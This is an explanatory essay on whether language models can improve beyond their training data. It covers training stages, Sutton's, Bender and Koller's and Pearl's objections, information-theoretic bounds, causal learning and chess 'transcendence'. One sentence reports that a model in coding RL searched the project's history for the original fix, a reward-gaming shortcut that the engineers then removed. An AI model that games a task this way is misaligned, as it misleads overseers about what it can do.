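# Whether language models can improve beyond their training data without physical experiments

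## How language models learn, and what going beyond the data means

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Engineers produce one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program predicts a very large body of writing well. Chatbots and coding assistants run on these models. Because people wrote most of the text a model learns from, researchers disagree about how far it can go beyond that text. Some hold that it can only recombine what its sources contain, and that new knowledge requires contact with the world. Others answer that feedback from a proof checker, a test suite, a simulator or a human expert can improve a model further without physical experiments. The terms "beyond" and "the training data" are ambiguous, though both camps tend to treat them as clear, and clarifying them takes some knowledge of how training works.

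### Pre-training

The first stage, pre-training, uses by far the most text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The model described in *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's report on its first in-house reasoning model, has a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens, so each prediction is a list of 200,019 probabilities. Nobody has to label the text, because each token serves as the label for the tokens before it, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

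A loss function turns each prediction into a measure of error. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c$$

Here $c$ runs over the vocabulary, $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability that the model gave to token $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. Only the term for the token that came next is left, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If that probability was 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it was 0.01, the loss is 4.6. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how each weight contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces the trained model.

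The loss measures only how closely the model's predictions match the text. Suppose a chess position appears often in the data, and players chose move A in 70% of the records and move B in 30%. The average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, even if B is the winning move.

Pre-training produces a base model. Given a quiz question, the model may answer it or write more quiz questions, since web pages contain plenty of both. According to Microsoft AI, this stage gives the model broad knowledge and skill at prediction, but does not determine how it should behave or approach long tasks.

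### Post-training

Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training, and it has two main methods. The first, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same loss as pre-training but different text. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable. The answers may be written by a person or by another model, and training on another model's answers is called distillation.

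In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying a given answer. Each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that this is practical because judging whether an output is good is typically easier than writing a good one. They also point out that the model learns only from what it tries, so if it keeps to the actions that have scored well so far, it can settle on a mediocre strategy and never find a better one.

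Language models face the same difficulty. Microsoft AI had its model attempt each problem 128 times and kept only problems with a success rate between 10% and 80%, because training relies on comparing attempts at the same problem, and there is little to compare when nearly all of them fail or nearly all succeed. A problem far above the model's level therefore contributes nothing to training until the model improves on easier ones.

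In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check decides whether an attempt is correct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects people's preferences, usually through a second model trained to predict them.

### Changing the weights and adding to the prompt

Both stages change the weights, and the change persists for every later user. A model can also take in information through its prompt, the text it receives when it is used. A chemist can paste last week's measurements into the prompt and ask questions about them, but the weights stay the same, and the next conversation starts without the measurements unless a person or program adds them again. Van Duijn and colleagues see a growing role for learning at the time of use.

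The same feedback can reach a model through its prompt or its weights. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) describes a weather-reporting model that uses both. The model writes code to answer a question, and if the code fails, the error is fed back through the prompt so the model can repair it within the same attempt. The developers then fine-tune the model on attempts whose final answer earned full marks from an automatic verifier, including repaired ones, which carries the successful behaviour into the weights. A version with 4 billion parameters (another word for weights) earned full marks and made the required tool call in 31.7% of its attempts, compared with 55.0% for a version with 27 billion, so the larger version started with more of its own successful work to learn from.

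A model's scores can also rise without new weights or new facts. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that running several copies of an agent in parallel and having the model verify the results raised the larger model's score from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. A report that a model "improved" may therefore mean that its weights changed, that it was given new information, or that it had more computing time.

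### Three meanings of "beyond the training data"

Every working model goes beyond its data in a weak sense, because it handles sentences nobody has written before. Developers check for this by testing the model on examples they kept out of training. A model that does well on the training examples but badly on the held-out ones has overfitted. Nobody disputes that language models pass this test to some degree. The dispute is about stronger claims, and people confuse at least three of them with one another.

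Researchers use the term transcendence for a model performing better than every individual who contributed to its training data. For example, a model trained on records of amateur chess games might play a move that none of those amateurs would have found. The records may already contain everything the move requires, spread across different players, with one sound in endgames and another alert to tactics. A single good move is little evidence of transcendence, since weak players find good moves too. The model has to score higher over many games than the best player in the data.

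Going beyond the data can mean **solving a problem whose solution appears nowhere in the data**. Proving a new theorem is a clear example. The theorem follows logically from axioms and earlier results in textbooks, but no page contains the proof, so someone has to search for it. In practice, it is hard to rule out that the proof was already somewhere in trillions of tokens of training text, since it might be in an obscure paper that uses different notation.

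Going beyond the data can mean knowing a fact that the data do not determine. Suppose a chemist changes one amino acid in an enzyme, and nobody has yet measured how fast the new version works. Published results on related enzymes may support a guess, perhaps a good one, but they are compatible with more than one value, and a model cannot tell which is correct by rereading them. It might still output the right number, but its data would give it no reason to prefer that number to nearby values.

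The distinction between the theorem and the enzyme is not sharp, because textbooks also contain the laws of physics, which in principle determine the enzyme's activity. If a computer could calculate that activity accurately enough from those laws, finding it would be a hard problem whose solution has not been written down, much like proving the theorem. Where that calculation isn't feasible, researchers have to measure the activity with an assay. Success in one of the three senses also doesn't imply success in the others. For example, a model that plays chess better than all the amateurs whose games it trained on has not shown that it can predict an enzyme's activity.

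### Where the feedback comes from

Feedback is any signal a model receives about the quality of its output. The most important difference between kinds of feedback is where their information comes from.

| Source of feedback | Who or what supplies the information | What it costs in kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | The authors of the text, before training begins | Collecting and cleaning text; computing time |
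| The model itself | The model, or a copy of it, judging its own output | Computing time |
| Exact checker | Fixed rules that people wrote down: the rules of logic or of a game, a test suite | Stating each problem in a form a machine can check; computing time |
| Expert | A person's knowledge and judgement | Hours of skilled work |
| Simulator | Equations, or patterns learned from earlier measurements | Building the simulator and comparing it with reality; computing time for each run |
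| Physical measurement | The material or organism under test, through an instrument | Samples, apparatus, staff and waiting |

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts the cost of reinforcement learning for its larger model at $2.6 million. Each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. Generating the attempts took 43.8% of the computing cost, updating the weights 43.5%, and grading by machine 12.7%. The labour of building the tasks is not included. If each of the 25,000 attempts needed a physical assay, grading would take a much larger share of the total.

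Working systems seldom keep to one row of the table. In Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, the expert and the machine divide the work. Both authors work at Surge AI, the company that built the datasets they evaluate. For one dataset, experts took PDF documents and wrote a question about each, together with a rubric, a list of criteria with the values a good answer should contain. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then compared every attempt with the rubric. If $c$ is the share of criteria met and $a$ is 1 when the attempt meets all of them and 0 otherwise, the reward is

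$$\frac{c + 0.5a}{1.5}$$

An attempt that meets eight of the ten criteria earns 0.53 and one that meets all ten earns 1, so the last two criteria add almost as much to the score as the first eight. The model never copied an expert's worked solution. The expert wrote their knowledge down once, and the judge model applied it as often as training required.

A model can also judge its own work against an outside source. Because text in Indian languages is scarce, NVIDIA had Gemma-4-31B-it translate English documents into twelve of these languages and then grade each translation from 0 to 100 against the original. NVIDIA kept translations that scored at least 75 and sent the rest back to be rewritten. The company concedes that a model grading its own translations may still favour them.

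An RLHF reward model is harder to classify because it reflects human judgement only indirectly. It is trained on people's preferences, but no person looks at the attempts it scores. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, takes all the rewards in its RLHF stage from a ready-made reward model, with no new human labels, and reserves that stage for open-ended qualities that no mechanical check can settle. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning without a reward model. It explains that every problem in the training set had an unambiguous programmatic check, so a reward model was unnecessary and its noise could have overwhelmed the useful signal.

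### Training data as a moving boundary

A base model's training data are its pre-training text. Post-training adds more data, some of which the model generates itself. This is easy to follow in Microsoft AI's recipe because the company used no text generated by language models in pre-training and tried to remove such text from the sources it collected. It pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, papers and news. It then trained the model on a further 3.55 trillion tokens, with more weight on science, mathematics and code, in a stage called "mid-training". At that point the model had seen no examples of the step-by-step reasoning that reasoning models write out before answering.

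Reinforcement learning began from there and added new human material. For science and mathematics, the company assembled more than 5 million problems from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competitions and commercial vendors. It graded the model's attempts against the answers of textbook authors and problem-setters, but gave the model no solutions to imitate. The company also used other models to check those answers. When the strongest of several solver models usually failed a problem, a judge compared that model's most common answer with the official one, without being told which was which. If the judge preferred the model's answer, the company dropped the problem.

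For programming, the company started from 102 million proposed code changes on the public site GitHub and ended with 265,617 usable tasks. Each task has tests that fail before a human programmer's fix and pass after it. The model gets the problem and the code, and has to write its own fix. In some attempts, the model searched the project's stored history for the original fix, so the engineers deleted everything later than the starting point. Pre-training also covered public GitHub code, however, so it may have included some of the fixes.

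Next, the company collected roughly a million of the model's successful attempts from a reinforcement-learning run, went back to the mid-trained model, fine-tuned it on those attempts and resumed reinforcement learning. It used this step, called self-distillation, to recover from failed runs and to transfer progress to newer base models. Attempts from a range of late checkpoints (saved versions of the model) worked better than attempts from the last one alone, possibly because they were more varied. The company used the same method to merge three specialist models into one, combining a model for science, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It finished with a short round of reinforcement learning.

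When the model finds a solution during such a run, that solution is outside its training data, but self-distillation then adds it to that data. Anyone who claims that a model has gone beyond its data therefore has to specify whether "its data" means only the human text from the first stage or also everything it has been trained on since.

Even the first stage varies between companies. NVIDIA continued the pre-training of its smaller model, Lightning, on a trillion tokens with a larger model as teacher. At each position, Lightning learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the 128 most likely next tokens. Training gave this match a weight of 0.9 and gave predicting the token that came next in the text a weight of 0.1.

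## The argument that learning from text has a limit

Four arguments support the claim that a model can learn only so much from text. They concern the goal of training, the meaning of words, the prediction of physical events, and the amount of information that text carries about the world. A reply to one often does not answer another. For example, rewarding a model for correct proofs gives it a goal other than imitating text, but proofs will not reveal how fast an unmeasured enzyme works.

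### Imitation and the missing goal

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that copying people can reproduce many human abilities but is unlikely to produce superhuman ones across many important subjects. David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Spelled out, the case against imitation goes like this:

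1. In pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, the loss falls when the model's predictions get closer to the text it is copying.
2. The people who wrote that text are sometimes wrong, and they miss good ideas.
3. Where the text is wrong or mediocre, the loss still pulls the model towards it.
4. So nothing in the procedure rewards a better answer that nobody wrote down.

Sutton goes further in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), saying that a language model has no goal, and that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say. Patel had suggested that imitation gives a model a useful prior, a set of reasonable first guesses that later training can improve. Sutton objects that a prior has to be a guess at some truth, and imitation provides no truth to check the guess against. When Patel then proposes next-token prediction as the goal, Sutton rejects it because predicting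 a token doesn't influence which token comes next.

Sutton is right about pre-training, but developers can add a goal afterwards. Patel points out that models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that such a model seems to have the goal of getting problems right. Imitation also makes that later training feasible, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and a model that had never read any mathematics would produce almost none. Sutton replies that mathematics is different because working out the consequences of assumptions is computation, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. This is an objection to a lack of contact with the world rather than to imitation, and it needs a separate argument.

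The claim is also slightly too strong for models that only imitate people, since a model that learns from many people with different weaknesses can outperform each of them.

Silver and Sutton extend the argument to human feedback. When an expert judges a proposed experiment by reading it, the reward reflects the expert's opinion and not the experiment's outcome. A strategy that the expert underrates earns a low score, even if it would have worked well. Silver and Sutton think this usually limits how well a system can perform, and they want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A person's rating of a cake, for example, is grounded if they have eaten it but a prejudgement if they have only read the recipe.

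Some grounded rewards do not require a laboratory. Silver and Sutton's examples include exam results, profits and the output of a materials simulator. Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. AlphaProof is their best evidence that a system can get past human data, and because it measured nothing physical, it is also evidence that a system can sometimes do so without experiments.

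They set a stricter requirement for science. They suggest that a reasoning system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that one from 300 years ago would have reasoned in Newton's terms. They argue that people moved beyond each way of thinking by testing hypotheses against reality, and that a system that never does so will become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. However, Einstein built special relativity largely from physics and experimental results that were already in print. Somebody had to run those experiments, but the people who had read about them had not yet worked out everything the results implied.

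Sutton and Patel also disagree about whether text is a sensible place to start. Sutton concedes that starting from human knowledge need not do harm, but says that in practice it always has. He speculates that this is because researchers become attached to it. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, he sounds more conciliatory, saying that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". His former student Javed says that any amount of pre-training is fine and that the big disagreement is over freezing the weights afterwards. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that keep learning, so they have a commercial interest in this diagnosis. The objection to freezing weights is a criticism of how companies deploy models, and a model that kept learning could still start from text.

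### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, a paper on natural language understanding, argue that a system which sees only text cannot learn what the text means. They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

$E$ is the set of expressions, and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, meaning what speakers are trying to convey. Each pair $(e, i)$ in the relation $M$ links an expression to an intent it can evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering $i$ from $e$. Training text contains many examples of $e$ but none of $i$, so Bender and Koller conclude that a language model cannot learn $M$, however much text it gets.

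Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is very good at statistics but has never seen the islands or anything on them. Once O can predict B's replies, it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. O manages small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B's attempt to build one went. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it repeats what B used to say in reply to similarly worded messages, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make them into a weapon. O doesn't know what to tell her. Bender and Koller got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a leading language model of 2019.

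Today's chatbots give sensible advice about using sticks against a bear. Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that more text would produce better replies, and answered that people keep forming new intents, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This assumes that O must either understand or memorise, but a system that has found the regularities behind the messages doesn't need a list of pairs. The story also exaggerates the contrast between O and B, because B can't see the bear either. B receives the same message as O and answers from earlier experience of sticks and animals. O has only overheard two people chatting, whereas a modern model was trained on the accounts of millions of people who had such experience. Tests can show whether those accounts are enough for a useful answer.

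However, Bender and Koller do not treat test results as decisive. They discuss translation systems that learn from two languages separately, without any translated examples. They write that if such a system matched the best conventional ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If that second explanation is always available, no model's performance can force anyone to give up the argument.

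Some philosophers reject the account of meaning behind the story. On a widely held view, what a word refers to depends on the community that uses it and on that community's contact with the thing. Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet he referred to elms when he said "elm", because other English speakers could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this view to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* People who had contact with elms wrote about them in the text a model learns from, so the model's word may inherit its reference from theirs. However, Putnam intended to speak the same language as everyone else, and it is not obvious that a model can intend anything. Bender and Koller would raise this objection, since they define meaning by intent.

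Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from text paired with photographs, or from datasets that label how one passage relates to another. In a variant of their octopus story, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without inputs or outputs, and then has to execute a program. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner might get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. Reinforcement learning on running code gives a model the results of execution as feedback, so the octopus argument applies at most to base models.

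Grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to, is separate from the ability to produce new knowledge. A program that prints a valid proof of an open conjecture has produced something new whether or not it understands the symbols. A chemist's use of the word "enzyme" is well grounded, but she still has to run an assay to measure a particular enzyme's activity.

### Predicting what people say and predicting what happens

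An agent that can predict the results of its actions can use those predictions to choose what to do. Researchers call the part that makes such predictions a world model. Sutton denies that language models have one. He told Patel that they can predict what a person would say, but "they don't have the ability to predict what will happen."

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long made a related objection. He argued in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* that planning requires a world model, and that animals and infants acquire most of theirs by watching the world, long before language or without it. Text is an incomplete record of the physical world because writers leave out what readers already know from experience, such as how a cup falls when pushed off a table. LeCun proposes training systems on video and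 other sensory data instead. Since nobody can predict every pixel of the next frame, these systems would predict an abstract summary of what comes next and ignore the unpredictable detail.

Predicting text often requires predicting events, but the objection depends on these being different tasks. A laboratory report describes what the chemist did and then what happened, and a bug report gives the command and then the error. To assign a high probability to the words that describe the result, a model has to predict the result, and if it gets this wrong during pre-training, the loss changes its weights. Patel made roughly this argument, and Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. That answer fits a conversation better than it fits the results section of a paper. Sutton's stronger argument is that an unexpected event does not change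 a deployed model, although a record of it may stay in the prompt for a while.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect prediction to produce something like a world model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules decide which squares of a grid are filled at the next step. The rules give rise to persistent shapes that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict the grid by running the rules, but one with less has to take shortcuts, and a good one is to learn what kinds of shapes there are and how each behaves. Shapes aren't part of the rules, so this observer learns things that the program generating the data never used.

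A predictor might therefore learn about objects from text, but text does not contain observations that nobody wrote down. Sutton and Javed base their argument in the Sequoia Capital podcast on this gap. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents just as complex. If so, no dataset prepared in advance can cover everything an agent will meet. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Engineers could generate artificial data to train it, but someone would first have to know what the right data look like. Sutton gives another example, the friction and wear in the motors of one particular robot.

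Sutton considers mathematics and games exceptions because people already know the model. The rules of a game determine which position follows a move, and a proof checker determines what a proof step leads to. He adds, with some hesitation, that nobody in the field has yet learned a model and then planned with it. DeepMind's MuZero did this for Atari games, and Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to systems that discover their own abstractions.

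### The data processing inequality

What survives of these objections is a point about facts that the text leaves open. Information theory makes it precise. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $D$ the training data and $M$ the trained model. The world influences the data, and the data determine the model, apart from some random numbers that have nothing to do with $W$. Mutual information, written $I(W;D)$, is the number of bits by which knowing $D$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. The data processing inequality is

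$$I(W;M) \le I(W;D)$$

The proof is short. We can count the information that $D$ and $M$ together carry about $W$ by starting with either of them:

$$I(W;D) + I(W;M \mid D) = I(W;M) + I(W;D \mid M)$$

The term $I(W;M \mid D)$ is the information about the world that $M$ adds to $D$. It is zero, because $M$ depends on the world only through $D$. Since $I(W;D \mid M)$ cannot be negative, $I(W;M)$ is at most $I(W;D)$.

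Suppose an altered enzyme is equally likely to be fast or slow, so there is one bit to learn. The only relevant text is a report of a result for a related enzyme, and such results match the altered enzyme's speed 80% of the time. The report provides about 0.28 bits of information, and no method of training on it can make a model guess correctly more than 80% of the time. Having the model write a thousand pages of commentary on the report and training it on those pages doesn't raise that limit, because all the commentary's information about the enzyme comes from the report.

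Feedback $F$ can raise the bound:

$$I(W;D,F) = I(W;D) + I(W;F \mid D)$$

An exact assay of the enzyme provides the missing 0.72 bits. A chemist who remembers an unpublished measurement of the same enzyme can provide as much information without a new experiment. A chemist who has read only the same report as the model adds no information about the enzyme, although she may help the model better use what it has read. A proof checker also adds no information about the enzyme, because its verdicts don't depend on whether the enzyme is fast or slow.

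The formula also limits how quickly a model can learn from feedback. A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" carries at most one bit of information, and less if the outcome was predictable. Patel asked Sutton whether a reward is too small a signal to explain everything a person learns in a new job. Sutton replied that an agent learns from everything it observes and that the reward is only a small part of that.

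The inequality limits a model to what its data contain, but readers may have extracted much less than that. A model can therefore learn things about the world that its human sources did not know, although people sometimes take the inequality to show that it can't. For example, two papers from different fields may together settle a question that neither settles alone. If nobody has read both, a model that combines them has found something new about the world without any new measurement.

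The bound also doesn't limit the discovery of theorems. If the axioms are in the data, then whether a statement follows from them is already fixed, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about it. In information theory, a proof therefore adds zero bits, even if mathematicians have looked for it for a century. The inequality doesn't explain why anyone would find the proof informative.

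### Learners with limited computation

Finzi and colleagues try to fix this problem. Their leading example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are both short, so the trained network contains almost no information by the classical measures, yet it is large and plays better than any person. Finzi and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power.

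Their alternative starts from a limit $T$ on computing time. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within that limit, take the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. A longer program is better only if it saves more bits in recording the data than it adds in length. The length of the program that minimizes this sum is the **epiplexity** of the data, which measures the structure that this observer can learn. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which looks like noise to the observer. A photograph of an animal has a lot of structure, but shuffling its pixels leaves almost only noise.

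On this definition, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. If it expands 256 bits into a million, the classical entropy of the output is still 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to a feasible amount of computing, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero. The new information is therefore noise, with nothing in it for a model to learn. Generating data can improve a model only if the data contains structure, which running a program does not guarantee.

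The theoretical results are weaker on how much structure data can contain. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least logarithmically with length. They describe this growth as very modest and far below what they see in some natural data. They estimate epiplexity heuristically, by training a network and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss. They also warn that the structure in high-epiplexity data may not be useful for a particular task.

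Still, the definition fits what people mean when they call a proof informative. Suppose a web page gives the product of two very large prime numbers. The product determines the primes, but no reader with an ordinary computer can find them. A program that somehow found the primes and added them to the training data would give a model something it could not have worked out itself. The bound for the enzyme is unchanged, because even a reader with unlimited computing power could not determine the answer from the report.

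### Correlation and cause

Causes give a cleaner example of a fact that data can leave open. Suppose a survey records whether people walk every day ($X = 1$) and whether they are in good health ($Y = 1$). Half of them walk. Of those who do, 80% are healthy, and of those who don't, 20% are. The shares of the whole population are then:

| | Healthy ($Y=1$) | Not healthy ($Y=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Walks ($X=1$) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
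| Doesn't walk ($X=0$) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The table fits equally well whether walking makes people healthy or healthy people are more likely to walk. Under the second explanation, half of the people are healthy for other reasons, and 80% of healthy people choose to walk, compared with 20% of unhealthy people. If a health service got everyone to walk, 80% of the population would be healthy under the first explanation, but the figure would stay at 50% under the second. Surveying a million more people would make the four numbers more precise, but it would not help to tell which explanation is right. Getting 50 randomly chosen people to walk would help, because about 40 of them would be healthy under the first explanation and about 25 under the second.

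Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, arranges such questions in a hierarchy. The lowest level covers association (how common is good health among walkers?), the next covers intervention (what happens if we make people walk?), and the highest covers counterfactuals (would this person have stayed healthy without walking?). Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that the walking example is typical. For almost every possible system of causes, knowing every answer at one level leaves some question at a higher level unanswered. A researcher can close the gap with assumptions, such as that health cannot affect walking, but those assumptions have to come from outside the lower-level data.

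Pearl concluded that a machine learning system that optimises some property of its data, while "making no reference to the world outside the data", remains at the level of association whatever its objective. If this applies to language models, they can never learn about causes from text.

### Learning to experiment from text

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that passive data need not be observational. A survey of walkers is observational because nobody intervened, but a clinical trial report contains the results of an intervention, even if a person or model only reads it. The internet is full of such records, from scientific articles to accounts of debugging a program, often with explanations of why something worked.

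Text can therefore supply the results of experiments that people have run and written up. Lampinen and colleagues also asked whether a system could learn *how* to experiment by imitation alone, and then use that skill on causes it had not encountered. They framed the question as whether an agent could become a scientist by reading a textbook about earlier experiments.

The first experiment used a small artificial world with five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new network of causal links between them, with new strengths. The agent, a small neural network, could set each variable once and watch what happened to the others. It was then told to make one variable as large as possible. The agent learned only by copying an expert program that tried every variable in turn, worked out the causes and took the best action. In training, D never influenced E, even indirectly, but in the tests the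 strongest influence on E ran through D.

The agent came close to the best possible score. Lampinen and colleagues checked whether simpler rules could explain its performance, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value, or choosing by correlation. The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched any of these rules. It had used its own experiments to find and exploit a causal link that was absent from everything it had copied. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to test only those five, once each, even for combinations of variables it had not seen during training.

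In a harder task that used images, the agent could change objects with a "magic wand" and pick them up, and had to find out which of three features (colour, shape or texture) earned a reward. Agents learned this task more readily if they also learned to predict explanations, in plain English, of which feature mattered and why. Explanations helped even when the examples were completely ambiguous because the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape went on to choose by shape, and likewise for the other features.

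Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered, and the test used the third. Chinchilla could apply the strategy to the new feature, but only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. This evidence is weaker than that from the agent experiments because the experimenters used only three prompts per condition and had picked the examples for how well they worked on the other two features.

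So Pearl's conclusion doesn't apply to text as a whole, though the experiments were simpler than real science. The networks of causes were small and had no feedback loops, and the agent's inputs and outputs were designed to fit them. The expert was also close to perfect, whereas the internet contains both good and bad experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that train by acting to learn more robust strategies than systems that only imitate.

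Their results also do not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem. In a follow-up test, the agent needed to intervene for itself, and observing the variables was not enough. In the five-variable world, the causes changed with every episode, so the agent had to run new experiments each time, however many episodes it had already seen. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of assay protocols may design a better enzyme assay than most chemists would, but that training does not enable it to predict the result.

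## How a model can outperform the people it imitates

A model that copies one person exactly, including their mistakes, can only equal that person, but a model that copies many people can sometimes outperform them all, an effect called transcendence. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this effect and works out some of the conditions for it.

### Copying the average and copying the majority

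Suppose $k$ people answer questions. Zhang and colleagues call them experts, however weak they are. Let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the score for that answer. The expert's average score is

$$R(f_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim f_i(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]$$

A model $\hat{f}$ trained on their answers transcends them if

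$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

If every expert contributes equally to the data on every question, the training loss is lowest when the model reproduces the average of their probabilities, $\hat{f} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$. Sampling an answer from this model amounts to picking an expert at random and asking them, so

$$R(\hat{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A perfect imitator of this kind cannot transcend its sources. More data would not help, since the proof already assumes an unlimited amount.

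However, the developer does not have to use the model's probabilities as they are. A setting called temperature, written $\tau$, sharpens or flattens them when the model produces an answer:

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of $\tau = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose three of five experts answer "yes" to a question and two answer "no", so the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. A temperature of 0.5 raises that to 0.69, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.98. At temperatures close to zero, the model almost always gives the most popular answer, as a majority vote among the experts would. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when this vote does better than the best expert.

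Whether it does depends on the experts. Suppose five of them each get 60% of yes/no questions right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three are:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

If five experts are each right 60% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. With 101 such experts, it is right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this argument about juries in 1785. The same argument shows that voting lowers accuracy when each expert is usually wrong. If each of the five is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Lowering the temperature of a model trained on their answers then makes it worse, because it chooses the most common answer more often.

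Majority voting can also fail to achieve transcendence when one expert is much stronger than the rest. If one of the five is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, the majority is right about 79% of the time. That is much better than the four weaker experts, but worse than the strongest one alone.

A model trained on a single person can also outperform that person. Zhang and colleagues consider an expert who knows the right answers but sometimes picks at random. Across many examples, the expert's errors are spread over different wrong answers and the right answer remains the most common, so a model at low temperature, which favors the most common answer, outperforms the expert.

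### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained language models with 50 million parameters, very small by current standards, on games people played on the website Lichess in 2023. Each game was a string of characters recording the moves and the result. The models were trained only to predict the next character, and never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

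With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They outperformed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. According to Stockfish's estimates, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This makes sense if weak players usually choose reasonable moves but blunder at critical moments. Different players blunder in different ways, so few make the same bad move, and the vote removes it.

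The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data lacked diversity. They measured how much players' choices varied in common positions and found less variation in datasets with higher rating limits. A player rated 1000 may play like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, while players rated 1500 may all miss the same ideas.

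That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only three models and from positions common enough to compare, which excludes most of the middle of the game. The two successful models also stopped at about the same rating despite their different data. Perhaps a small model that plays without being given the board position cannot get much beyond 1500, whatever games it is trained on.

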